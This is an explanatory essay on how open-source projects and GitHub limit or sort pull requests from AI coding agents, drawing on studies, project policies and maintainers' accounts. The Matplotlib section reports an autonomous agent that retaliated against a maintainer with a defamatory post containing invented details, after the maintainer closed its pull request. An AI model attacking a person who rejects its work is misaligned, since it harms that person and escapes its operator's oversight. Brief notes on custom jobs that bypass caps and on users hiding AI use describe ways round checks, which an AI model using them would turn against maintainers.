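Some of GitHub's other controls help. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, only one agent job per AI engine runs at a time, so a later run has a chance to find an earlier one's pull request. A workflow's author can also set a limit of one to ten runs per user over a period of up to three hours. But this limit applies to runs, not pull requests, and by default it exempts everyone with write access, who may well start most of the runs.

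Branch names can come closer to enforcing one pull request per issue. GitHub normally adds random characters to the name the agent chooses, so each run gets a new branch. With `preserve-branch-name` on and `recreate-ref` off, if a second run chose the name `fix-212` again, the branch would already exist and the software would open an issue instead of a second pull request. GitHub offers `preserve-branch-name` for projects with naming conventions. Using it to limit pull requests works only if the agent chooses the same name twice, so the project still relies partly on instructions.

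A more reliable method is to search for an existing pull request first. GitHub puts a hidden marker with the workflow's name in everything a workflow creates. A project could add a step that looks for an open pull request with that marker and the issue number, and cancels the run if it finds one. This check wouldn't depend on the model, but the product doesn't include it and projects have to write it themselves, so the complaint is justified.

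### Work that needs several pull requests

Fixed caps can also hinder good work. Suppose issue 212 leads to a crash fix, a new option for renaming files and a correction to the manual. A reviewer would rather have three small pull requests than one large one.

An author can allow three pull requests for one issue with `max: 3`, and each then gets its own branch. GitHub also accepts a value supplied when the run starts instead of in the file, so a maintainer could enter 3 for this job and leave the usual limit at 1. This removes much of the advantage of written rules in handling exceptions. Unless the author also turns off the automatic "Fixes #212", merging the first of the three will close the issue.

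In GitHub's preview announcement, a representative of the online used-car retailer Carvana said that the company uses the product for changes that span several repositories. A customer quoted at a launch is hardly an independent source, but the example suggests that the limits allow larger jobs. The all-or-nothing rule is harder to defend for these jobs, because if the agent splits the work into four parts under a limit of three, the maintainer receives none of them.

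### Ways around the checks

According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so they depend on how each project configures its workflows. A custom job is code that the workflow's author adds to process the agent's output. If that code has a token with write access and opens a pull request for every line it receives, the cap on `create-pull-request` doesn't apply.

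GitHub's specification forbids write permissions for the agent's own job, and the company has a script that checks for them. A project that makes an exception has to put it in a file that other members can review, and the protected `.github` folder keeps the agent from adding an exception through a safe output. These are advantages over a prompt instruction, since nobody can tell in advance whether the model will follow one. But a person still has to notice when ten lines of custom code have bypassed the limits.

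The larger gap is that these settings apply only to agents that the photo program's maintainers run themselves. A stranger's agent never reads the maintainers' workflow file, so a `max` of 1 won't stop five strangers from sending five fixes any more than OpenHands' written limit would. To stop them, the project needs to limit what it accepts from outsiders.

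## Letting the receiving project set the limit

Some people argue that the maintainers who review pull requests should decide how many to take on at once. Only they know how much time they have, and a limit in the repository's settings applies whatever instructions an outside contributor's agent has.

The burden also differs between projects, which is a reason not to impose one limit on all of them. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published in October, estimates from survey responses that low-quality "AI slop" makes up 25% of incoming pull requests overall and 31% on large projects. Among maintainers, 59% overall and 69% on large projects say contributions have grown since generative AI arrived. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports from the same survey that maintainers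 of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern.

### GitHub's limit on open pull requests

Until this summer, GitHub gave maintainers only broad controls. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes temporary restrictions, lasting from 24 hours to six months, that can block very new accounts, everyone who hasn't contributed before, or everyone without write access. In February the company added two permanent settings, announced in *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). One turns pull requests off, and the other lets only people with write access open them. Either would block the five competing fixes for issue 212, but it would also block good fixes from people without write access.

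The pull request limit, which GitHub launched on June 17 (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026), is milder. The administrator of a public repository chooses how many pull requests a user without write access may have open there at one time. A user who reaches that number can't open another until one of theirs is merged or closed.

Suppose the photo program sets the limit at two. A contributor opens one pull request with a fix they wrote by hand and has Copilot open another. They have now reached the limit, because an agent's pull requests count toward its user's total. Without this rule, people could get around the limit by assigning their work to Copilot, whose pull requests show a bot as the author. The contributor can still open any number of drafts, which don't count. If the contributor proves reliable, the maintainers can add them to a bypass list, which holds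 up to 100 users and exempts them from the limit without giving them write access.

One advantage of this design is that nobody has to work out whether an agent wrote the code. The same limit applies to everything a user submits, so contributors gain nothing by hiding that they used one.

Exempting drafts makes sense because reviewers can ignore them. But some agents, including those that follow OpenHands' GitHub skill, open drafts by default, so an outsider's agent could leave twenty open without reaching the limit. Each draft may also use machine time unless the project excludes drafts from its automated tests.

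The cap also limits how many pull requests a user can have open at once, not how many they can send in a week. Once a maintainer closes a bad pull request, its author can immediately send another. And because GitHub counts each user separately, the setting protects a project much better from one prolific sender than from many occasional ones. Under a limit of one, five strangers could each open a pull request to fix issue 212.

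GitHub expects the cap to change what people send, because someone with only two slots has to choose their best work before a maintainer sees any of it. This is plausible for a person, but an agent working through a list of bugs by itself may wait for the next free slot.

### Controls added since June

The day after the launch, GitHub listed four more controls it was planning or considering. By early December it had released most of them, at least in part.

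Archiving came first, in July, when GitHub gave administrators a way to close, lock and hide pull requests, singly or in bulk (*Repository admins can archive pull requests*, 2026). Anyone else who visits an archived pull request gets an error, as if it didn't exist. GitHub chose this over deletion partly because some organisations must keep records. Archiving clears spam from public view, but it also hides any explanation that the author or the next contributor could have learned from.

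GitHub had planned two controls for issues. The first, released in June, lets a project allow only collaborators to open issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). In August, GitHub extended this permission to trusted helpers who sort issues but can't change code (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). The second control, a cap on each user's open issues, doesn't appear to have shipped. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, worries more about restrictions on issues than about restrictions on code, because people who don't program mainly report problems through issues. With the June setting on, the user who found the photo program's crash couldn't have opened issue 212.

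In August, GitHub also let organisations set one pull request limit across all their repositories, an option that wasn't on the June list. Automatic exemptions followed on October 28. Chiang reports that a project can now lift the cap for accounts above a chosen age, or for people with a chosen number of merged pull requests in that repository. The June plan had also mentioned organisation membership as a basis for exemption.

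These exemptions save maintainers from keeping a list by hand, but qualifying for one is weak evidence that a contributor is trustworthy. Accounts age on their own, and someone could get pull requests merged by fixing typos. Chiang points out that in two attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from accounts that other developers already trusted. An exemption should therefore only let a person send more pull requests, and reviewers should read them just as carefully.

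The fourth idea was to catch people who send pull requests to hundreds of repositories at once. In June, GitHub was still exploring how to do this, and it doesn't seem to have released anything since. A user can therefore have three pull requests open with each of hundreds of projects, and each project would see only its own three.

### A cap of three at Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine that other programs use to search and analyse data. It had about 300 open pull requests this summer and 500 by mid-October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) is a maintainer's account of how the project responded.

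One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours on September 3. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some submitted over 500. Lamb doubts that any person gave much attention to that many. He believes that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review. Lamb thinks most of the people involved probably meant well, since a prompt such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects" isn't obviously harmful.

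Lamb used to think that anyone who had learned DataFusion's code and procedures well enough to open a pull request deserved a review, because the effort showed that they cared about the project. Once there were more pull requests than the maintainers could read, Lamb could no longer give each one a review and found the situation "deeply demotivating".

After a public discussion, Apache DataFusion limited people without write access to three open pull requests, not counting drafts. Its contributor guide explains that coding agents have pushed the number of open pull requests far beyond what reviewers can handle. Lamb adds that the limit makes contributors choose their most important changes and explain the choice, which helps reviewers decide where to spend their time.

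A cap of three would have forced the September account to hold back nine of its 12 pull requests or submit them as drafts. It could do much less about the other half of the problem, the growing number of new contributors. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. A hundred newcomers with three pull requests each would recreate the summer's backlog.

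On December 1, the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and Lamb didn't expect that to change. The cap may still have helped, since the backlog might have grown faster without it. The project also made several other changes during the same few months, so nobody can separate their effects. But maintainers can't count on a cap of three to shorten the queue.

The project had clearer success with its tests. DataFusion belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects share machine time on GitHub Actions. Test runs used to start within a minute or two, but on some days this autumn they waited more than seven hours. DataFusion then moved the tests for contributors' pull requests into the contributors' own forks, where the tests use the contributors' GitHub Actions capacity. This shifted part of the load to contributors without turning anyone away, and the time to run tests in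 the main repository fell back to minutes.

Maintainers also began closing pull requests much sooner. A script labels accounts that open many pull requests as "Prolific Author", and maintainers close those accounts' pull requests if review comments go unanswered or the replies are plainly unedited agent output. The project asks agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight.

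None of this replaced careful review. Lamb now asks for changes far more often, even on pull requests that another maintainer has already approved, because some maintainers seem to approve whatever a coding agent has approved. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before the project merged it. In another case, the project received a series of patches that each added a special case for one kind of query and introduced bugs that made other queries return wrong answers. The maintainers stopped taking the patches and started on a general design. A cap on each user couldn't have prevented the problem, because the patches came from several people.

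DataFusion's limit also works against its contributor guide's advice to split a contribution into several smaller pull requests when possible. Someone whose change has five parts can now submit three and wait, or combine the parts into pull requests that are harder to review.

### Which pull requests maintainers call slop

DataFusion is one busy project. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained a term such as "slop", "ai spam" or "rejected ai", since maintainers often rename or label the ones they reject. The search found 1,959 pull requests. Removing 173 false matches by hand left 1,786 from 76 repositories, covering the period up to the end of July 2026.

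The search misses any project that closes such pull requests without using these words, so the researchers treat their count as a minimum. The sample is also uneven, with about 42% of it coming from two repositories. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for AI models, supplied 454 pull requests, and Click, a library for building command-line programs, supplied 291.

Flagged pull requests were rare until the second half of 2025. The researchers found 13 from that September, 50 from October, a peak of 342 from May 2026, and 335 from July. Some of the increase may come from the spread of the phrase "AI slop" itself.

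Projects closed 97.9% of the pull requests without merging them, half of those within about six hours. They merged 11, and 27 were still open. A high closure rate is expected because the sample consists of pull requests that maintainers had already marked as worthless, so the figure doesn't show how often projects reject AI-written code in general. Maintainers often close these pull requests the same day, so a user who reaches a cap may soon have room to send more.

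The flagged pull requests don't look unusual. The median one has a single commit and changes two files, the same as in a large study of pull requests from before AI coding tools. Two thirds link to an issue, so a project couldn't filter most of them out by requiring a link. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of them, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. This favours a cap that counts every pull request over a rule that relies on contributors to disclose AI use honestly.

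The number of pull requests per author gives less support for caps. The pull requests came from 1,074 people, and the median author opened only one in the whole sample. In Click, 256 authors opened the 291 flagged pull requests, so even a limit of one per user would have let in at least 256 of them. A cap would restrain the exceptions, including one person who opened 52. The data end about six weeks after GitHub launched its limit, so they can't show how well it works in practice.

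They also read each discussion and recorded why maintainers or bots had flagged or closed the pull request. A pull request can have more than one recorded reason.

| Kind of reason | Maintainers' reasons | Bots' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | Too little evidence of testing 67; build failure 42; AI signature in the code or commits 7 | Too little evidence of testing 10 |
| Bad code | Incorrect fix 64; possibly malicious 3 | None |
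| Work already done | Duplicate of an open pull request 76; issue already fixed 18; replaced by another pull request 12 | None |
| Poor knowledge of the project | Pointless change 92; speculative change 46; issue assigned to someone else or still under discussion 15; trivial change 5 | Issue assigned to someone else 1 |
| Unreasonable changes | Changes make no sense 122; inconsistent changes 49; wrong size 37; low quality 36 | Low quality 4 |
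| Broken rules | AI policy 141; contribution guidelines 88; misuse of the repository 13 | Contribution guidelines 79 |
| The contributor | Author's profile 82; author stopped responding 20 | Author's profile 12 |
| Personal judgement | "Looks AI to me" 117; opposition to AI contributions 9 | "Looks AI to me" 54 |
| No reason given | 439 | None |

About a quarter of the pull requests in the sample (439) had no stated reason, although the paper's abstract says that most had none. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439. In the other projects, maintainers usually gave a reason, if only a brief one.

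### The cost to newcomers

Critics object that these controls filter pull requests by sender instead of by the quality of the code. A rule about new accounts could block the best fix for issue 212, complete with a test for accented file names, because its author joined GitHub last month. The table partly supports this complaint. Maintainers and bots rejected or flagged pull requests 94 times because of the author's profile and 171 times because the pull requests looked AI-generated. A bot in the Transformers repository lists a new GitHub account and an unusually high number of forks within 24 hours among its common reasons for flagging, though neither shows whether the code works.

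Adding the 439 cases where the maintainer gave no reason brings the total to 704, or about 40% of the pull requests if none of these entries overlap. Without Transformers and Click, it is closer to 30%. However, these maintainers may well have read the code first. Raskin and colleagues suggest that fatigue explains many of the silent closures, though some projects may have a policy of not replying. The author's profile, the clearest case of judging the sender, comes up in only about 5%.

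Nobody knows how many of the rejected authors were sincere beginners. The researchers concede that maintainers may have mistaken inexperienced people's work for an agent's. They find some reassurance in how few authors protested (4.1%), but a discouraged newcomer might leave without protesting. They also cite an earlier study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which found that merge rates for one-time contributors fell in 2025 relative to those for other contributors. GitHub's caps didn't exist then, so they can't have caused the drop. The one-time contributors' code may have got worse, or reviewers may have become less patient with strangers.

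Caps on open pull requests also burden newcomers, who lack the older accounts or merged work that GitHub's exemptions require. Contributors at the cap can't open another pull request until someone merges or closes an earlier one. In a project with 500 pull requests waiting, a beginner's three careful patches could sit unread for weeks and block a fourth.

The maintainers of Godot, an open-source game engine, restrict what newcomers work on instead of how much they send. Under their June policy, *Changes to our Contribution Policies*, anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs explicit permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. They can start with bug fixes and documentation. Newcomers need more patience under this rule than under a cap, but they at least know which work is welcome.

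Maintainers reply that without limits they would have to stop accepting outside contributions. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew values GitHub's cap because it lets the project keep taking them at a level its maintainers "can cope with". A limit of three also leaves room for most beginners, who start with one patch.

They can also answer that they don't have time to judge the code. Automated checks help in some cases. According to Chiang, nobody at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spends time reviewing a pull request until it passes all 200 of the project's automated test jobs. A similar check would catch the build failures in the table. It would help much less with changes that are pointless, make no sense or fix the wrong thing, because recognising those takes someone who knows the project. Maintainers cited these three problems 278 times in total.

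This reflects a disagreement about what review is for. If review only decides whether a patch is good, the sender's identity shouldn't matter. But many maintainers also use it to train future maintainers. Godot Engine's announcement describes reviewing as tedious work that is rewarding when it teaches a new contributor and demoralising when the feedback goes to a machine. Lamb likewise plans to focus on helping people who use DataFusion and want to understand it better. On this view, it is reasonable to ask who sent a patch and whether they intend to stay.

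This is a good defence of caps, which mostly just make an honest newcomer wait, but a weaker defence of closing a pull request because the account is new. A beginner can't become a maintainer if nobody reads their first contribution. Projects that do this could at least state the reason and give the author a way to try again. When the bot for Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, closes a pull request, it invites the author to resubmit if they think the closure was a mistake.

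It is also hard to choose a number. In July, the developers of MapServer, an open-source program for publishing maps online, considered a cap of three, and one of them agreed, saying "your guess is as good as mine". They were also discussing three pull requests from an account whose profile described it as an agent on its first task. The cap would have allowed all three, but Rouault (2026), in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, wanted to close them because there was "clearly no human" behind the account.

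## Refusing contributions from unsupervised agents

The MapServer developer wanted to close all three of the agent's pull requests for reasons other than their number. Some maintainers think projects should refuse every unsolicited pull request from an agent unless a person understands it and takes responsibility for it. They would let contributors use as much AI as they like to write a change, but not leave an agent to find projects, send code and reply to reviewers by itself.

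### What projects have written down

Many projects now publish an AI policy, which sets out what contributors may do with AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied 281 of these policies. They started with the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, looking for dedicated policy files and searching contribution guides for terms such as "LLM" and agent instruction files for the word "policy". After removing false matches by hand, they had policies from 245 repositories, about one in eight. They added 36 from well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel.

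The three researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified each on six points, such as whether AI may write code and how much a person must be involved. To check their consistency, two of them separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements.

| Use of AI | Policies that permit or encourage it | Policies that forbid it | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
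| Writing code | 234 | 42 | 5 |
| Writing comments and other messages | 41 | 78 | 162 |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 47 | 41 | 193 |

Among the policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Permission is usually conditional. In 67.3% of the policies, the contributor must be heavily involved, for example by reviewing, testing and being able to explain the change. Only three policies accept low involvement.

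The researchers also counted 188 measures against AI slop. The most common were closing pull requests with little or no review (91) and banning users (39). Another 26 (13.8%) prohibit fully autonomous agents. Only three cap the number of pull requests, but caps are probably more common than that, because maintainers can turn on GitHub's limit without mentioning it in a policy.

Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden". That overstates the number of explicit bans, which is 26 measures among 281 policies, or about 9%. The description is fairer if it also covers policies that require contributors to understand the code, because an agent working alone can't meet that condition. Even then, the researchers found no policy for most of the 2,000 repositories.

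It is unclear whether the rules are becoming stricter or looser. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI and 74% required a person in the loop. The later study found a higher rate of permission, but the two used different samples and categories, so the difference may not reflect a change in projects' views. Individual projects have moved in both directions. One rewrote its policy to forbid agents from interacting with its repository, while another dropped its ban on AI-written pull requests and added guidance for agents.

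Starship, a tool for customising the command line, prohibits contributions from any "unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop". Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide* requires "meaningful, task-specific human supervision" and refuses unreviewed "AI dumps".

Policies differ on whether an agent may open a pull request if a person has checked the work. DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, tells agents that read its policy to have their users submit the contribution instead. The *Contributing guide* for Matplotlib, a charting library, also bars outside agents from creating issues, pull requests or comments. An agent that follows OpenHands' prompt and waits for its user's request before opening a pull request would still break Matplotlib's rule.

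### One pull request to Matplotlib

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, which gets about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun sent the project a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) noted that the change addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue" and that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on its own from a user's computer.

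Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request under a policy that required a person who could show that they understood the change. The agent's account then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the post used his past contributions and personal information to accuse him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It also presented invented details as fact. An apology followed, but the post stayed online.

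None of the limits discussed so far would have prevented this. The agent sent Matplotlib one pull request for one issue, which a cap of three pull requests would have allowed, and it worked through GitHub's command-line tool rather than a browser.

Nobody knew who was responsible until the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously, six days after the attack. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open source. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said the agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. The agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

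The operator rarely intervened. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and a line instructing it not to stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised, though Shambaugh found it half-hearted.

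It is uncertain how much the agent did by itself. Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in, which suggests automation. He put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, and he based these estimates partly on an anonymous account of events that nobody can verify. 404 Media also urged caution about such agents, because people had produced much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

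The case is therefore weak evidence about what agents do when left alone, but better evidence about accountability, since under any of the three explanations Matplotlib couldn't identify the account's owner. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went quiet. Under Matplotlib's *Community management guide*, moderators may now ban an agent or bot immediately, but should file a conduct report before seeking a permanent ban on a person.

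### Someone to answer for the code

Fedora, a Linux distribution, holds contributors accountable for what they submit. Under its *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), anyone who contributes vouches for the submission's quality, licence compliance and usefulness, whatever tools they used. Under webpack's *Ai Policy*, contributors should also be able to answer questions during review and be confident that their work deserves "scarce maintainer time".

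Suppose the photo program's maintainers merge an agent's fix for issue 212, and a month later users in Japan find that it has renamed their files wrongly. The maintainers can ask another model to explain the code, but they can't ask it to accept blame or take more care next time. They also can't decide whether to trust the contributor's next patch if no person is responsible for the account.

An operator can take away an autonomous agent's credentials or switch it off, so a comment from the MJ Rathbun account was wrong to argue that an operator could do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Under its terms of service, GitHub already counts whoever directs the use of an account as a user, but maintainers often can't see who that is. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, and make those operators liable.

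Licensing is a second reason to want a named person. Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and language models sometimes reproduce their training data almost word for word. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* warns of "license laundering", in which a model reproduces code without its original licence conditions. Codeberg is particularly concerned about copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms.

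Supervision does little to solve this problem. A person who has read every line of the photo program's fix still may not recognise ten lines from somebody else's project. Supervision does give the project a person who has accepted responsibility, which may help in a dispute, but it doesn't make the code any less likely to contain someone else's work. The licensing argument is therefore a better reason to refuse all AI-written code than to refuse only the unsupervised kind.

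### Teaching and consent

Shambaugh had spent longer describing the speed improvement, working out a solution and measuring its effect than writing the code would have taken. Shambaugh did this so that a beginner could learn how to contribute by making a real change, and considers that effort "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". Matplotlib now closes AI-generated pull requests for its beginner issues. Hora and colleagues found two policy changes elsewhere that also bar AI from easy issues that come with instructions.

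The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to merge, regardless of who wrote it. The purpose of the issue was to teach beginners, and a beginner would have learned something even from a rejection. That was a reason to consider who wrote the code, although one could argue that Shambaugh should have rejected it on technical grounds and avoided the quarrel over authorship.

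Involving a person doesn't guarantee that anyone learns. Hanakai's *AI contribution policy*, from a group of Ruby software projects, warns that passing a maintainer's feedback to a model "won't help anyone grow". The argument that contributing should teach people is strong for work that a project has set aside for beginners, but weaker for an urgent crash, where users mainly need a fix. Projects also accept one-off patches from experts who have nothing to learn.

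The last reason is that the maintainers have not consented to hear from the agent. The *AI contribution policy* of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, exempts automation that the project has approved and asks people to propose new automation to the maintainers before deploying it. On this view, a maintainer who labels issue 212 for OpenHands has agreed to hear from an agent, but that agreement doesn't extend to a stranger's agent, even if its code is equally good. Hanakai applies the same principle to well-known products and disallows Copilot's and Claude's agents if they act in its spaces without human approval.

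A public repository that accepts pull requests has already invited strangers to send code, and few of them ask first, but the project can still set terms, just as it can require tests. Those terms can also cover conversation. Ibis' *Automated Code and AI* asks contributors to a Python data library not to use a model to communicate for them, except for translation or grammar, and forbids agents that submit pull requests without human review. The 78 policies that forbid AI-written messages suggest that many maintainers who are willing to read AI-written code still want to discuss it with a person.

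### When the code host sets the rule

Codeberg, a nonprofit code host, has changed its terms of use to bar users from sharing projects that "mostly consist of code written by 'generative AI'-tools" (Borisov, *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*). Its members approved the change in July by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions. The new clause cites unclear copyright and too few safeguards against harmful code.

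This is a different test from supervision because, as Borisov points out, the clause has no exception for code that a person has reviewed. It also applies to the projects that Codeberg hosts, so a project with an active community that accepts some AI-written pull requests is unlikely to be affected. Codeberg's informal guidance is closer to the maintainers' concern. Under that guidance, projects that agents create autonomously may no longer be welcome, and neither may users who send AI-written contributions against a project's policy. A project on Codeberg can therefore expect some support from the host when it bans agents.

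SourceHut (2026), another code host, went further in August with new terms that prohibit original content written with generative AI, including code, issue reports and emails. Users may still consult a model privately and then write the code themselves. SourceHut cites wasted machine time and disregard for software licences, but says its reasons are more about "politics and ethics than anything else", above all AI's effect on the climate. By contrast, GitHub prohibits excessive automated bulk activity, whether or not a person supervises it.

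In *Codeberg Divides*, open-source developer Ronacher (2026) objects that Codeberg's rule is vague and probably hard to enforce. He couldn't say what share of his recent projects a model had written. He would prefer either a complete ban or rules aimed directly at spam and heavy use of resources.

### Can a maintainer tell?

Supervision is even harder to measure than authorship, because a pull request that someone studied for an hour can look the same as one they never opened. In the study of pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, fewer than one in six contributors had disclosed using AI. Codeberg reports that some people instruct their models to hide signs of AI use, while others are accused of using AI for work they did themselves.

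A ban can therefore fall hardest on the agents that declare themselves. MJ Rathbun was easy to recognise because its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. If the operator had used an ordinary name and not disclosed the agent, the same code might well have received a review. Some projects even require contributors to remove signs of AI use. Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, makes them delete any line that credits a model as co-author, so that they take ownership of every line of code.

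Neither Codeberg nor SourceHut plans to scan for AI-written code. SourceHut relies on its users' honesty and will suspend those it catches lying. The threat of suspension will deter people who want to keep their accounts, but someone running a disposable agent has little to lose.

Projects can test for a person more directly. Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript code, labels pull requests that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. This takes maintainers little effort, though an agent that writes its own replies may pass. DataFusion's maintainers ask more of contributors. Lamb, for example, had one author read the long comments in a pull request and restate them in their own words, and after a few rounds the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. The code improved, but Lamb had to spend the time that a ban is supposed to save.

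A ban is still useful when the evidence is clear, because maintainers can close the pull request without first arguing about the code. Well-meaning operators can also learn from it that their experiment isn't welcome. For doubtful cases, Requests has a rule that is easier to apply, which permanently bans accounts for bot-like behaviour such as mass pull requests, "whether they belong to a human or not". Maintainers can see that behaviour without guessing whether a human runs the account, but the rule wouldn't have covered an agent like MJ Rathbun, which sent Matplotlib only one pull request.

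## Welcoming many agent contributions and sorting them by machine

Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT is glad to receive pull requests from strangers' agents. "It's basically somebody else paying for your compute," Tindle said in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*. People who share this view think the real shortage is reviewers' time. They would put no limit on agents' attempts and would use software to find the ones worth a maintainer's attention.

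### AutoGPT's checks

In May, AutoGPT had about 150 open pull requests, many written by agents. The project first tried better contributor guides and a wiki, which made no difference because coding agents didn't look for them. It then put instructions where agents would load them. Copilot and Codex ignored the first version, which used Claude Code's file format, so AutoGPT switched to AGENTS.md files in the same folders as the code they cover. Instructions for work that spans several folders are in skills. One skill includes an instruction to write a test for any interface component the agent adds in certain places.

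AutoGPT's *pr-create* skill first checks whether the current branch already has a pull request. If it does, the agent gives its address and stops. Otherwise, the agent fills in a template that asks why the change is needed, what it does, how it works and how it will be tested. AutoGPT warned agents that it would close pull requests that ignored the template and built a tool to do so, but the agents complied before anyone had to use it. The wording of the test plan also triggers a skill that starts the application and tries out the change, so filling in the template leads the agent to run its own code.

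Automated checks block a merge until tests run enough of the code, and AutoGPT's backend sets the threshold at 80%. Agents notice the block and write the missing tests. But a line counts as covered if a test runs it, even if the result is wrong.

One of AutoGPT's checks is meant to require a person. Contributors must sign a licence agreement through a browser login, which agents are bad at, and AutoGPT closes the pull request if nobody signs within a week. OpenHands' GitHub skill bans using a browser for GitHub, so an agent that follows it would probably have to leave this step to its user. The check will become less useful as agents get better at operating websites.

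Tindle says AutoGPT now gets almost no broken pull requests, but instead gets working ones that don't fit its plans. This is one maintainer's impression, with no counts to support it. Tindle also welcomes GitHub's cap on open pull requests.

Some of AutoGPT's additions made things worse. Early on, the project put AGENTS.md files everywhere, which drew agents' attention to irrelevant parts of the code. GitHub concludes that a bad instruction file is worse than none. AutoGPT also turned off an agent that commented on failed tests, because the tests failed so often that the comments became a nuisance. Its most thorough review tool starts eight agents with different jobs, runs the whole application and uploads screenshots. It is so expensive that AutoGPT now uses it only on very small or very large pull requests.

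### Vercel's agents for the AI SDK

Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses its own agents for more of the work of maintaining the AI SDK, its open-source toolkit for building applications on AI models. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes a system with a separate agent for each job, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it or reviewing the fix. Each agent runs in an isolated environment with only the passwords and keys its job requires.

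In July, a user asked for a way to exclude chosen websites from the toolkit's web search. One agent labelled the issue as a feature request. Another wrote a short program to confirm that the option didn't exist, then drafted a specification. A third wrote the code, tested it by running a real search with Wikipedia blocked, and opened a pull request. A review agent rated the risks as low and approved the change. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, read the evidence and the code before merging it.

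The system then opened two more pull requests to add the feature to older versions of the toolkit. None of the three pull requests for the issue was a duplicate, so a strict limit of one per issue would have blocked two useful changes.

After about four weeks, Vercel's agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests that the project merged each week. Open issues fell by about 17%, from 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August. The project also had almost 800 open pull requests in June, but Grammel and Dodds give no later figure, so their post doesn't show whether the review queue has shrunk.

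Two other projects report larger reductions in open issues. Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites, used a research agent that could read issues and test old bugs but couldn't close anything. Hernanz (2026) writes in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* that maintainers checked the agent's findings and made the decisions. The agents for Astro, another web framework, reproduce a bug and prepare a trial version with a fix. Phillips explains in *How we built a software factory* that the agents open a pull request only after the person who reported the bug confirms that the fix works.

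| Project | Open before | Open after |
|---|---|---|
| AI SDK issues | 1,022 | 844 |
| AI SDK pull requests | Almost 800 | Not reported |
| Next.js issues | 2,244 | 995 |
| Astro issues | Over 200 | About 30 |

Astro's confirmation step could help with issue 212. Before any maintainer had read the code, the user who reported the crash would try the fix on real photographs and might well object to losing the accents.

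Sorting by machine also seems to work well on old reports. Of the 1,462 issues that Next.js closed, 56% were already fixed or were duplicates, and users had reopened only three by early September. However, the two-week window for reopening had not yet ended for the latest closures, and people who reported a bug years ago may not have noticed that their issue had closed.

*Clawsweeper* sorts issues and pull requests for OpenClaw, the agent software behind the MJ Rathbun account. It reviews each one without write access and keeps its findings in a single comment that it updates. A separate program rechecks the project's current state before closing anything. That program won't close a pull request as a duplicate if the evidence that its replacement works is weak or if the replacement can't merge cleanly. This rule reduces the risk of closing a good fix in favour of a broken one.

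Even so, OpenClaw includes an optional budget for each outside author's open pull requests. If an author exceeds it, OpenClaw gradually closes their oldest weak ones. The budget is off by default, but it suggests that people who rely on machine sorting may still want to limit volume.

### The case for several attempts

The strongest reason to want more attempts is that independent attempts fail in different ways. A project that accepted only the first fix for issue 212 might never see the best one.

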